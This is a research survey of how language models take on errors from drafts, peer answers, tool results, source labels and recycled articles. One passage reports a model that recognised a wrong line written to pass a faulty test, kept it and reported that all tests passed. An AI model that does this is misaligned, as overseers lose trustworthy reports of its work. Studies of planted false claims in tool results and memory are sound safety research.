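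Warnings take less effort but have had mixed results. Telling the receiver that the draft might contain errors helped less than naming the evidence the draft contradicted, and naming the wrong piece of evidence did not help at all. A warning worked better in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), where GPT-4.1 sorted items into categories, sometimes after seeing a wrong label from an earlier judge. Without a warning, it switched to the wrong label in 17 of 167 cases it had judged correctly alone, compared with 7 of 163 with a warning. The label may have been easier to disregard than a draft with a paragraph of reasoning, but neither experiment compared the two.

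### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

A receiver may also see answers from several models at once. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) answer multiple-choice questions alone, then again after reading answers without reasons from six simulated peers.

In the comparison condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, 47 points more than in the comparison condition. When all six agreed on the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, only 19 points more.

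Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They offer two reasons. A bare answer may be enough to make a model doubt a correct belief but not enough to help it solve a problem it got wrong, and the questions a model first gets wrong are also harder.

However, the comparison condition exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead the models than to correct them. The right answer already had three votes in that condition, more than any other option, so the models had received much of the benefit of correct peers before all six agreed. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were unanimously right. It almost always followed the group, but when measured by the increase over the comparison condition, it appears more than twice as easy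 to mislead as to correct. The other three models did abandon correct answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones.

A larger experiment found the opposite. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, against unanimous groups of peers and compared each model's answers with those it gave alone.

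| Questions | Correct answers switched to the peers' wrong one | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, open answers) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

These models accepted corrections more readily than errors on all three sets, so the asymmetry that Qu and colleagues found does not hold for all language models. It may depend on the models, the questions or the comparison condition.

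A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on MMLU and 42.5% on SimpleQA. Peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers that only gave an answer, while peers that added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive. Models that were more accurate on the multiple-choice questions resisted better, but larger models did not. The link between accuracy and resistance was much stronger across MMLU's 57 subjects, where models yielded least in the subjects they knew best (a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and yielding).

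Hussain and Nielbo then tried to make the models more resistant. With the most effective earlier method, a prompt to reflect before answering, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer of the corrections. Every prompt that demanded an immediate answer had a similar effect, protecting correct answers but also making models reject valid corrections.

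Step-by-step reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and accept right ones, but only where they could work out the answer themselves. In mathematics and the physical sciences on MMLU, it raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. This may be why it did so little in Gong and colleagues' experiment, where receivers had to interpret passages rather than derive an answer, and a draft could supply a plausible interpretation.

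### Stronger models

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model by current standards, and all the peer experiments above used open-weight models. Better models lose less from wrong drafts, at least in mathematics. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify each and then asked for a new solution. On four sets of competition problems, the averages with one wrong solution were as follows:

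| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Each set contained only 10 to 21 problems, and the researchers chose them because they were hard for open-weight models. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are therefore uncertain, but they are clearly far smaller than the loss for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

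Telling the open-weight models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts still resembled the wrong draft more than attempts they made without seeing it. A model can apparently reject an answer and still keep part of the approach that led to it.

Other participants' answers still influence the newest models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, by having them choose words to complete sentences. When the prompt said that one other participant had picked a word the model sometimes used, the model chose that word 22 percentage points more often. With ten participants, the increase was 49 points. The other participants'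 choices had practically no effect when the word was far in meaning from the model's usual choice. The sentences had no single right answer, so following the group was not an error. But if the pattern extends to facts, strong models would be most vulnerable to the plausible mistakes that capable drafters make.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a current model that recognised an error and let it stand. Claude Opus 5.5 took over a programming task in which one line of code returned 9 for one input, to match a faulty test. A scripted colleague argued that the line would never matter in practice. Claude wrote that the right value was 0, but kept the line and handed in the work with a note that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra, given the same code and pressure, passed the evaluation. A single case is weak evidence of how often either model would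 do this, but Claude, like DeepSeek with the film directors, made its mistake after writing down what was wrong.

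## Whether naming the source changes what a language model accepts

In the HotpotQA experiments, the prompt introduced each draft as a teammate's work. A model might defer to a teammate but be more wary of the same text from another source. If so, developers could protect it from wrong drafts by changing a few words in the prompt. Researchers have tried naming several kinds of source, and their results seem to conflict.

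### One draft under different labels

Gong and colleagues chose HotpotQA questions that a receiver could answer correctly alone but that the draft got wrong. They showed the receiver the same draft with four different introductions, and in a fifth condition they hid the draft. The table shows how many correct answers each receiver abandoned.

| Introduction | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
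|---|---|---|---|
| From a teammate | 17 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| No source named | 18 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 70 |
| From a teammate, with an instruction to put the evidence first | 16 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 4 of 70 |
| Draft hidden | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 0 of 70 |

The draft clearly led the receiving models to abandon correct answers, but how it was introduced made no detectable difference. Together, the three models abandoned 30 of 198 correct answers when the draft was attributed to a teammate and 27 when it was attributed to an unverified tool. The total was also 27 when they were told that the evidence "takes precedence over the draft".

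A small experiment can miss a real effect, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than 5 percentage points. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek passed on HotpotQA, but the appendix reports only that most pairs of introductions passed for these two models. Kimi abandoned too few answers for some comparisons to be informative. On LBMusique, only 8 to 15 questions per receiver qualified, and most tests were inconclusive.

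The evidence for equivalence covers only two receivers on one benchmark, and none of the labels presented the draft as the work of an expert or a reliable instrument.

### A number from a tool or from a user

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that the source of an answer had a large effect on whether models accepted it. They gave arithmetic problems with proposed answers, which were often wrong, to nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They presented each answer either as a tool's output or in a sentence from the user, with no working in either case.

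All nine models adopted wrong values more often from the tool, with odds about 3 times higher for Qwen3-4B and about 100 times higher for Llama-3.1-70B. The type of tool, a calculator or a Python program, made little difference.

The user's wording mattered much more. All nine models adopted a wrong value more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. So a user could gain some of a tool's influence by mentioning one.

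Kawada and Kellis explain the tool's advantage with a model of how a message changes the odds between the proposed value and the right answer:

final log-odds = w × (log-odds before the message) + boost from the message

A receiver that follows the rules of probability keeps its earlier preference in full and adds the new evidence to it, so w = 1. The measured weights were all lower, at 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's sentence and 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool's output. If a model initially favours the right answer by 20 to 1, that lead shrinks to about 6 to 1 with w = 0.6 and to less than 2 to 1 with w = 0.2, before the boost to the proposed value is added. A tool label therefore strengthens the proposed value and also weakens the model's earlier preference.

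The tool's advantage shrank in six of eight models when the wrong value was one the model already found plausible. Such values are persuasive whatever their source. Gemma-4-31B, for example, adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong values. For two Llama models, the tool had an advantage in arithmetic but a disadvantage once the analysis also included word problems, systems of equations and logic puzzles.

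### Do models use a quick check on the value?

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models use a *certificate*, their term for a quick test that any right answer must pass. For example, the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, because 4 × 8 + 5 does. A reported value of 138 fails this test, but 137 passes even though the right answer is 127. A certificate can therefore expose some errors but can't prove that an answer is right.

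The researchers compared wrong values that kept the right last digit with wrong values that were about equally far off but didn't. A model that checks the last digit should prefer values with the right one in multiplication, but not in exact division, where that digit is hard to work out. All nine models showed this pattern.

However, models tended to find values with the right last digit more plausible before they saw any message. In comparisons between equally plausible values, the two Gemma models and Qwen3-14B showed the clearest evidence of using the check, while the effect was near zero in the Llama models.

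In logic puzzles, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. Yet when twelve models were asked to solve puzzles, they adopted invalid proposed solutions 93–100% of the time. The researchers also asked the models in separate conversations whether the same solutions were valid, with room to work through them, and eleven models rejected at least 90%. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when checking, although it adopted all of them when solving the puzzles.

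It is easier for a model to reject a solution when asked to judge it than to think of judging it unprompted. In further experiments on scientific problems, the models had room to work before answering, but ten of the twelve typically used almost none of it. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted wrong values in 21% of the answers it worked on longest, 45% of those it worked on least, and 93% when it had to answer briefly.

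### An expert, a majority, another AI or a student

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested claims that came with no reasoning. They asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each question appeared in 11 versions, giving 220,000 outputs. One version was neutral, and others added a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was a wrong answer. The models had to reply with just a letter.

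The main measure is a kind of correct-to-wrong change. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version and answered with a valid letter after the added sentence:

switching rate = answers that changed to the named wrong option / all such questions

Averaged over the four sources below, GPT-5.4 chose the named wrong option in 21.4% of all valid answers. This figure includes answers to questions it had also got wrong in the neutral version. Its switching rate was lower, at 10.1%.

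| Model | Expert | Majority | Another AI | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| All four | 41.1% | 12.5% | – | – |

The expert had the most influence on every model. Every source named the same wrong option for a given question, so the difference can't come from some options being more tempting than others. The cleanest comparison is between the expert and the majority, because both English sentences use "chose", while the student's uses "guessed".

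The smaller rates are harder to interpret. The researchers did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the source. The models also answered each neutral question only once, and some of their right answers may have been lucky guesses.

Ravikiran and Vohra acknowledge that following an expert isn't necessarily a mistake. Accuracy was 84.9% when the expert named the right option, 30.0% when the expert named a wrong one and 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence instead. If experts were right 80% of the time, mentioning their choices would raise accuracy to about 74%. Mentioning the choices of a majority that was right equally often would raise it to 68%. The gain is larger with experts because the models follow them more often than they follow majorities, even when the experts are wrong.

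The researchers also tried stating how often the source was right:

| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma followed a source described as right 90% of the time much more often than one described as right 20% of the time, which is sensible. Qwen followed both about equally often. All four models switched answers more often for an unnamed "subject expert" than for the 90% source, even though the "expert" label gave no accuracy figure.

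### Tool results and plain text

A model may store an unchecked guess in its memory and get it back days later as a tool result that looks like an official record. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) describes three studies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 motivated by this possibility. The model had to name an item's colour code or abstain. Apart from a planted claim, nothing in the conversation indicated the right code.

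| Where the wrong code appeared | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | – | – |
| In the assistant's own earlier message | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | – |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | – | – |
| In a plain-text record | – | – | 60 of 60 |

A claim doesn't have to arrive as a tool result for a model to accept it, although the first two studies seem to show that tool results carry special authority. In Study 3, the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and told Claude to inspect both. Claude adopted the wrong code all 60 times it appeared in plain text. This doesn't prove that the two formats are equally persuasive, because a tool result could not have scored higher.

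The "unchecked" mark did not reduce the number of wrong codes Claude adopted, but it seemed to reduce the number of correct ones. When the planted code was right, Claude gave it in 11 of 12 trials without the mark and 3 of 12 with it. Claude had no way to tell right codes from wrong ones, so it makes sense to combine the two sets of trials. Across both sets, Claude gave the planted code in 25 of 36 trials without the mark and 18 of 36 with it, a difference that could be chance. The marked version also added nine other fields, so the effect of the word "unchecked" itself is unknown.

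Bronder declines to name a mechanism, because too many explanations fit the results:

- The instructions told the model to retrieve or inspect the records, so it may simply have been following them.
- Opaque item names and colour codes look like a test, and the model may have given the answer it thought the test wanted.
- A record may have given the model enough reason to stop abstaining, without making it believe the code.
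- Anthropic's interface requires a tool result to follow a tool call and come before any text in the same message, so an experimenter can't vary its role, its link to the call and its position separately.
- Anthropic may have trained the model to treat tool results in a particular way.

The rate for tool results also fell from 14 of 24 to 7 of 24 in four days under the same settings, and Bronder can't tell whether this was chance or a change in the service. In an earlier run with a reliable checking tool, Claude used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. That run used different instructions, so it doesn't measure how much the tool helped.

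### Why the results differ

| | What the receiver got | What else it could use | Sources compared | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | A draft with reasoning | Passages containing the answer | Teammate, unverified tool, none named | None detected |
| Kawada and Kellis | A number | The problem, which it could work out | Tool, user | Tool stronger in arithmetic |
| Ravikiran and Vohra | An option letter | Its own knowledge | Expert, majority, AI, student | Expert strongest |
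| Bronder | A record stating a code | Nothing | Tool result, earlier message, plain text | Depended on the set-up |

One hypothesis is that a source label adds little when a model can also see the reasoning behind an answer. With a bare number, the model can assess only the value and its source, while a draft also gives it an argument to assess. This fits the finding that models usually kept a correct answer when a draft's reasoning supported that answer and only its conclusion was wrong.

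Another hypothesis is that the labels on the drafts were too weak to matter. "Teammate" doesn't imply accuracy the way "expert" and "calculator" do, and "unverified" may cancel any authority that "tool" adds. The multiple-choice results support this hypothesis, since the gaps between the majority, the other AI and the student were mostly small compared with the expert's lead.

The source seems to matter even when a model has the means to find the right answer. It had a large effect on the arithmetic problems, which contained everything needed to solve them. Models might resist wrong answers better when a passage states the right one than when they have to work it out, but no experiment compared the two.

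Changing the label could have had a measurable effect on responses to the drafts, since GPT-4o-mini abandoned 27% of its correct answers after a teammate's draft. If the change had altered the odds as much as the smallest tool effect in arithmetic, that figure would have moved to about 10% or 55%, and the experiment would probably have detected it. But the studies also used different models, and some models respond to sources much more than others. To test these hypotheses, researchers would have to give the same models the same wrong answers, with and without reasoning, under both "expert" and "teammate" labels.

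### Claimed and authenticated sources

In all four experiments, the receiver's only evidence of where a message came from was the conversation itself. Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance. *Claimed provenance* is an origin stated in the text, such as "my calculator showed". *Role-based provenance* is the message's place in the conversation, such as the slot for tool outputs. *Authenticated provenance* is an origin established by something outside the text.

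Anyone who can write a message can claim in it that an answer came from a particular source. If a model gives extra weight to messages that mention a calculator, a user without a calculator can get the same weight by mentioning one. The slot for tool outputs offers more protection, but only if nothing except the tools can write in it.

Authentication guards against forged messages. For example, a tool can use a secret key to compute a code from its output, and software outside the conversation can check that code before the model receives the message. A forger without the key would almost certainly fail the check.

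This establishes who sent the message, not whether it is true. Let t be the share of messages with a given label that really come from the named source, r the source's accuracy and f the accuracy of the forgeries. Then

accuracy of labelled messages = tr + (1 − t)f

Suppose 80% of the labels are genuine, the source is right 95% of the time, and forgeries are right 10% of the time. Labelled messages are then right 78% of the time. Perfect authentication makes every label genuine (t = 1) and raises accuracy to 95%. The remaining 5% of messages are genuine but wrong, like the calculator's 137. A memory store has the same weakness, because authentication can prove that a note came from the store even if nobody checked what the note says.

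Knowing a genuine source's accuracy doesn't settle whether to follow it either, because a receiver that is more accurate on its own needs a more accurate source to benefit. Kawada and Kellis estimated that a source that is right 60% of the time, and whose errors are close to the truth, would help all nine models on problems they rarely solve alone and hurt them on problems they usually solve alone.

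### The same labels for people and models

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels.

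| Label | People's average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |

People rated sound comments at about 3.84 whatever the label, so the gap between sound and fallacious comments was around 1.4 points without a label and 0.5 with either of the labels that put a human first. With the AI label, the gap was about the same as with no label, much as AI labels on headlines failed to improve discernment. People who saw the two human-first labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean they read less critically.

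All the comments were in fact by humans with AI assistance. One of the two labels that most weakened people's judgment was therefore true.

The labels had little effect on the models. Their ratings varied slightly with the label overall, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and labels did not change how well the models distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones. The models also separated the two kinds of comment less sharply than people who saw no label. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude, and the gap for those people was larger.

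This result is consistent with both hypotheses about the drafts, since the models had a whole argument to assess and the label "written by a human" is weak evidence of its quality. However, Nahar and colleagues measured how the models rated comments, not whether they adopted a comment's conclusion. In the multiple-choice experiment, newer versions of two of these models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave up 17% and 37% of their correct answers after a single sentence about an expert.

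## What happens after a wrong answer has been accepted

Most of the experiments so far end when the receiver gives its answer. In practice, a wrong answer can stay in the conversation, pass to another system, enter a record or appear in an article that models and people later read.

### In the same conversation

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what language models do after accepting a false claim. Each model first had to answer a factual question correctly when it was asked in two different wordings. A scripted user, rather than another model, then pushed a particular wrong answer in up to four messages, ending with an appeal to a trusted reference. When the model gave the wrong answer as its own, the researchers saved the conversation and tried several continuations from that point.

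In one case, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, correctly placed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, then accepted the wrong answer, Belgrade. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not give it as a definite answer. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

The researchers tested corrections on 115 cases in which one of three small models had accepted a wrong answer: 52 from Llama, 45 from Qwen 3.5 4B and 18 from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the user supplied the right answer without any evidence, the models answered correctly in 108 cases (94%). They also gave 108 right answers when asked the original question in a new conversation.

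The models also followed false corrections. When the user made a false claim and included a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases. The passage helped a little. By a looser automatic count, 33 answers contained the right fact with the passage and 7 without it. The models mostly went along with whatever the user had just claimed, so the 108 successes don't show that they recognised the truth. Correcting them this way depends on the user already knowing the right answer.

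To find out what made the error persist, Dutta and colleagues took another 46 cases in which Llama had accepted a wrong answer and varied the context it was given before a final question. The question always included an instruction to disregard earlier claims.

| What Llama saw before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 |
| The question and its own first, correct answer | 32 |
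| The question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The conversation itself therefore made the error persist in Llama. The same comparison showed no significant effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, which usually recovered even with the whole conversation in context.

The models also repeated a false answer less often when the conversation presented it as an unverified quotation instead of asserting it. Across 167 cases where Llama or Qwen had adopted a false answer, they repeated it 13 times when it was quoted and 70 times when it was asserted. The difference was 58 percentage points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. The quotation both removed the endorsement and added a warning, so the experiment can't show which change reduced the repetition.

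How often a model accepts false answers is a poor guide to how long its errors last. In a larger run, Llama 3B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer at similar rates (95.8% and 92.5%). When the user then asked them to set the claims aside and answer again, Llama recovered in 24 of 300 cases and DeepSeek in all 62. Six models running on commercial services, most of them much larger, accepted far fewer false answers and recovered in 79 of 87 cases.

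Those recoveries followed an explicit request to ignore the false claim. People have no reason to make that request unless they suspect an error, and the model's stated confidence gives them little warning. In another test of Llama and Qwen, 123 of 124 false answers under pressure came with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

Starting a new conversation removes the false claim, but also anything useful the user has said. The researchers automated this remedy with software that, whenever a model changed its answer, asked the question twice in new conversations and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. This cut the number of persisting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none.

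### In the next system

A wrong draft can make the next model abandon a correct answer, but some errors get past the next model, in reports that a later system uses to decide what went wrong. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six companies, from the certification of raw materials to delivery at a shop. An AI agent at each company examined the paperwork and filed a report. If it saw a problem, it could name the step where it thought the problem had started. Another model, the auditor, read the reports and decided which company was responsible.

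All six agents in a chain ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and never saw one another's reports. In half the simulated deliveries, Arslan planted one defect, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures.

The auditor, a Qwen model, rarely accused anyone without an agent raising an alarm first. It blamed nobody in the 7,996 deliveries that had no defect and in which every agent stayed silent. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of cases with GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. Its instructions stated that there might be no defect and that reporting none could be correct.

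### In the record of who was responsible

When there was a defect, the auditor usually chose a company that at least one agent had suggested. In 59.5% of the cases with GPT agents, no agent had suggested the right company. In those cases, the auditor identified it only 4.1% of the time, while a random guess among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time.

Arslan then deleted one clause from each report, "Suspected origin: step N", and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the auditor found the right company with GPT agents.

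| What the agents had suggested | Reports with the clause | Reports without it | Original paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong companies | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| The right company, by at least one agent | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |

Deleting the clause recovered 41.2 points where the agents were wrong but lost 14.7 where one was right. The agents' observations therefore contained useful evidence, but the auditor made little use of it when the reports also included a conclusion.

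Whether to delete the clause depends on how often the agents are wrong, as with removing suspect drafts. With these gains and losses, deletion raises overall accuracy when the agents miss the right company in more than 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2), or about 26%, of cases. The threshold for Claude agents is about 25%. They missed the right company in 27% of cases, and deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy (63.2% to 63.5%). With GPT agents, overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%. That is only about half the rise expected from the table, so the overall result presumably covers a somewhat different set of cases.

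The threshold of about a quarter doesn't apply to other auditors. When the GPT agents were wrong, GPT-5 gained 23 points from the deletion and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 39 when reading their reports. When an agent was right, one of these auditors lost 17.5 points and the other lost 30. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the gains were larger and there was no detectable loss.

The deletion test was exploratory, and the results did not support Arslan's preregistered hypothesis about shared responsibility in longer chains. The later tests with stronger auditors and software delivery followed plans fixed beforehand, so the evidence that wrong suggestions cause harm is fairly convincing, although both settings were artificial.

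The GPT agents' mistakes also show how separate reports can give false corroboration. When a record was missing, these agents blamed the first company in 95% of cases, regardless of where the defect had entered. Although no agent had copied another, a second report blaming that company added very little to the first, because both came from the same model, which tended to repeat this mistake.

### In published text

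A false claim can also spread through articles that models write and later read. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short news articles over five rounds about 12 facts, such as where NASA held a 2015 briefing on Mars. For each fact, the models received eight accounts in every round, six of them false.

From the third round on, Liu compared two versions of the process. In the first, two of the twelve places in a writer's input held articles from the previous round. In the second, those two places held additional outside accounts, three quarters of them false. Each version produced 96 articles in the final round.

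| Final-round articles that... | Outside accounts only | Earlier articles fed back |
|---|---|---|
| contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| endorsed the false claim | 22 | 14 |
| explicitly rejected the false claim | 15 | 18 |
| adopted the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Feeding articles back raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.5). Endorsement fell by 8.3 points and rejection rose by 3.1 points, but both changes could be due to chance. The results also varied by model and fact. Kimi K2.6 accounted for most of the increase, and for one disputed quotation, fewer articles repeated the false version without rejecting it.

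Writers often kept the false detail but changed who was claiming it. The NASA briefing took place in Washington, but the false accounts put it in Houston. When earlier articles were fed back, all eight final articles about the briefing mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it. When only outside accounts were used, six mentioned it without rejecting it and two endorsed it.

Doubts and attributions can thus survive rewriting along with the error. An article that attributes a false location to other people may report accurately what they said and still pass the location on to the next writer. Liu did not test what human readers would believe.

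One article reported that "most community posts" placed the briefing in Houston. This correctly described the accounts the model had received, but the false accounts were copies of a single altered text, so the majority was not evidence of where the briefing took place.

Removing the detail from earlier articles did little good. In a further experiment, Liu replaced false details with vague wording, so that "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". A model given the edited article wrote "Houston" again, presumably because other accounts in its input still named the city. Over the 12 facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles before the edits and 36 after them. When the experiment was repeated, the count was 36 both before and after. The edits were limited, because only 28 of the 60 earlier articles in the full experiment had a detail that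 could be edited. Still, the result suggests that correcting one copy of an error achieves little while writers keep receiving the others.

### When many people agree

People can produce the same kind of false majority after seeing one AI verdict. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a social media platform shows an AI verdict on a news story and users then post their own verdicts in turn. Each user sees the AI's verdict and all the earlier posts.

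In a hypothetical case, ten users are each right 70% of the time on their own, and an AI is right 85% of the time. The users know these figures, their errors are independent, and true and false stories are equally common. The AI says that a story is true.

1. The first user privately thinks the story is false. The AI's verdict favours "true" by 85 to 15, and her own impression favours "false" by 70 to 30. Together they favour "true" by about 2.4 to 1, so she posts "true". She would also have posted "true" if her impression had agreed with the AI.
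2. The second user knows that the first would have posted "true" either way, so the post tells him nothing new. He faces the same choice as she did and also posts "true".
3. The other eight do the same.

An outsider who treats the ten posts as independent judgments multiplies ten odds of 70 to 30 together and gets about 4,800 to 1 that the story is true. The real odds are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, because the posts contain no information beyond the AI's verdict. There is a 15% chance that all ten users are wrong. A thousand more such posts would make the outsider more confident without changing the real odds.

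Lu and colleagues use the term *Gateway* for the point at which the AI is as accurate as one user alone. If the AI is at least that accurate, every user who reasons this way follows it. If it is less accurate, the first users post their own impressions, so some independent evidence reaches later users. If the first post agrees with the AI, everyone after it follows the AI, because the AI and that user together outweigh any later user's impression. If the first post disagrees, the second user also posts their own impression. If that post disagrees with the AI too, everyone after it rejects the AI's answer. If it agrees, it cancels the first post, and the next user is in the same position as the first.

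When users are right 70% of the time, a group below the Gateway ends up correct in 62% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 89% of those where it is right. Above the Gateway, the figures are 0% and 100%. A stronger AI makes fewer errors, but above the Gateway the group never corrects them.

Real users defer to the AI less than the model predicts. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people each, in which the AI was right 75% of the time and people alone were right about 51.5% of the time. The average person gave the AI's verdict about half the weight of their own first impression, which was still as much as three or four earlier posts, whereas the theory predicts that everyone would copy the AI. About 20% of people belonged to a subset that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The ten identical posts are therefore an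 extreme case, but the AI did influence groups, and when it was wrong, well under half of the groups reached the right verdict.

Showing each user a verdict from a different AI would reduce the problem. In the simulations, a group that trusted AI too much overcame a wrong verdict about 97% of the time with this approach, but never when everyone saw the same verdict. The simulated AIs made independent errors, whereas real models often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

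### What a provenance record has to keep

A record that lists only the last author of each post would show that ten different people wrote the ten posts. To judge how much evidence their agreement provides, a reader has to know what each of them saw before posting and whether any of them checked the story.

| What really happened | Odds that the story is true |
|---|---|
| Ten people judged it independently | about 4,800 to 1 |
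| Ten people copied the AI's verdict | about 5.7 to 1 |
| Three people judged it before seeing the AI and agreed with it, and seven copied | about 72 to 1 |
| One person checked the original source and found no error, and nine copied | about 57 to 1 |

The last row assumes that the check catches 90% of errors and never rejects a true story. Passing the check multiplies the odds that the story is true by ten, and the nine copies don't change those odds. The same ten names would appear under the story in all four histories.

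Liu proposes keeping a record that links each text to its source, each rewrite to the material it used, and each edit to the claims it changed. A model could then detect that six accounts of a briefing in Houston all came from one account. Lu and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose whether a majority reflects independent judgments or responses to one AI signal. Arslan suggests storing observations separately from conclusions, so that an auditor can examine the evidence before seeing whom the agents blamed.

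A simple "checked" mark would be weak protection, because it is another conclusion that the next reader may repeat. The checker should record what they compared the claim with and what they found. Otherwise, a check against another copy of the same error would count as confirmation.

Readers also have to use the record. People used a support indicator when researchers set it to match the truth. But in Bronder's experiment, marking a stored record "unchecked" did not make Claude adopt a wrong code less often. None of these researchers tested whether a record of shared origins and checks makes people or models accept fewer wrong answers.
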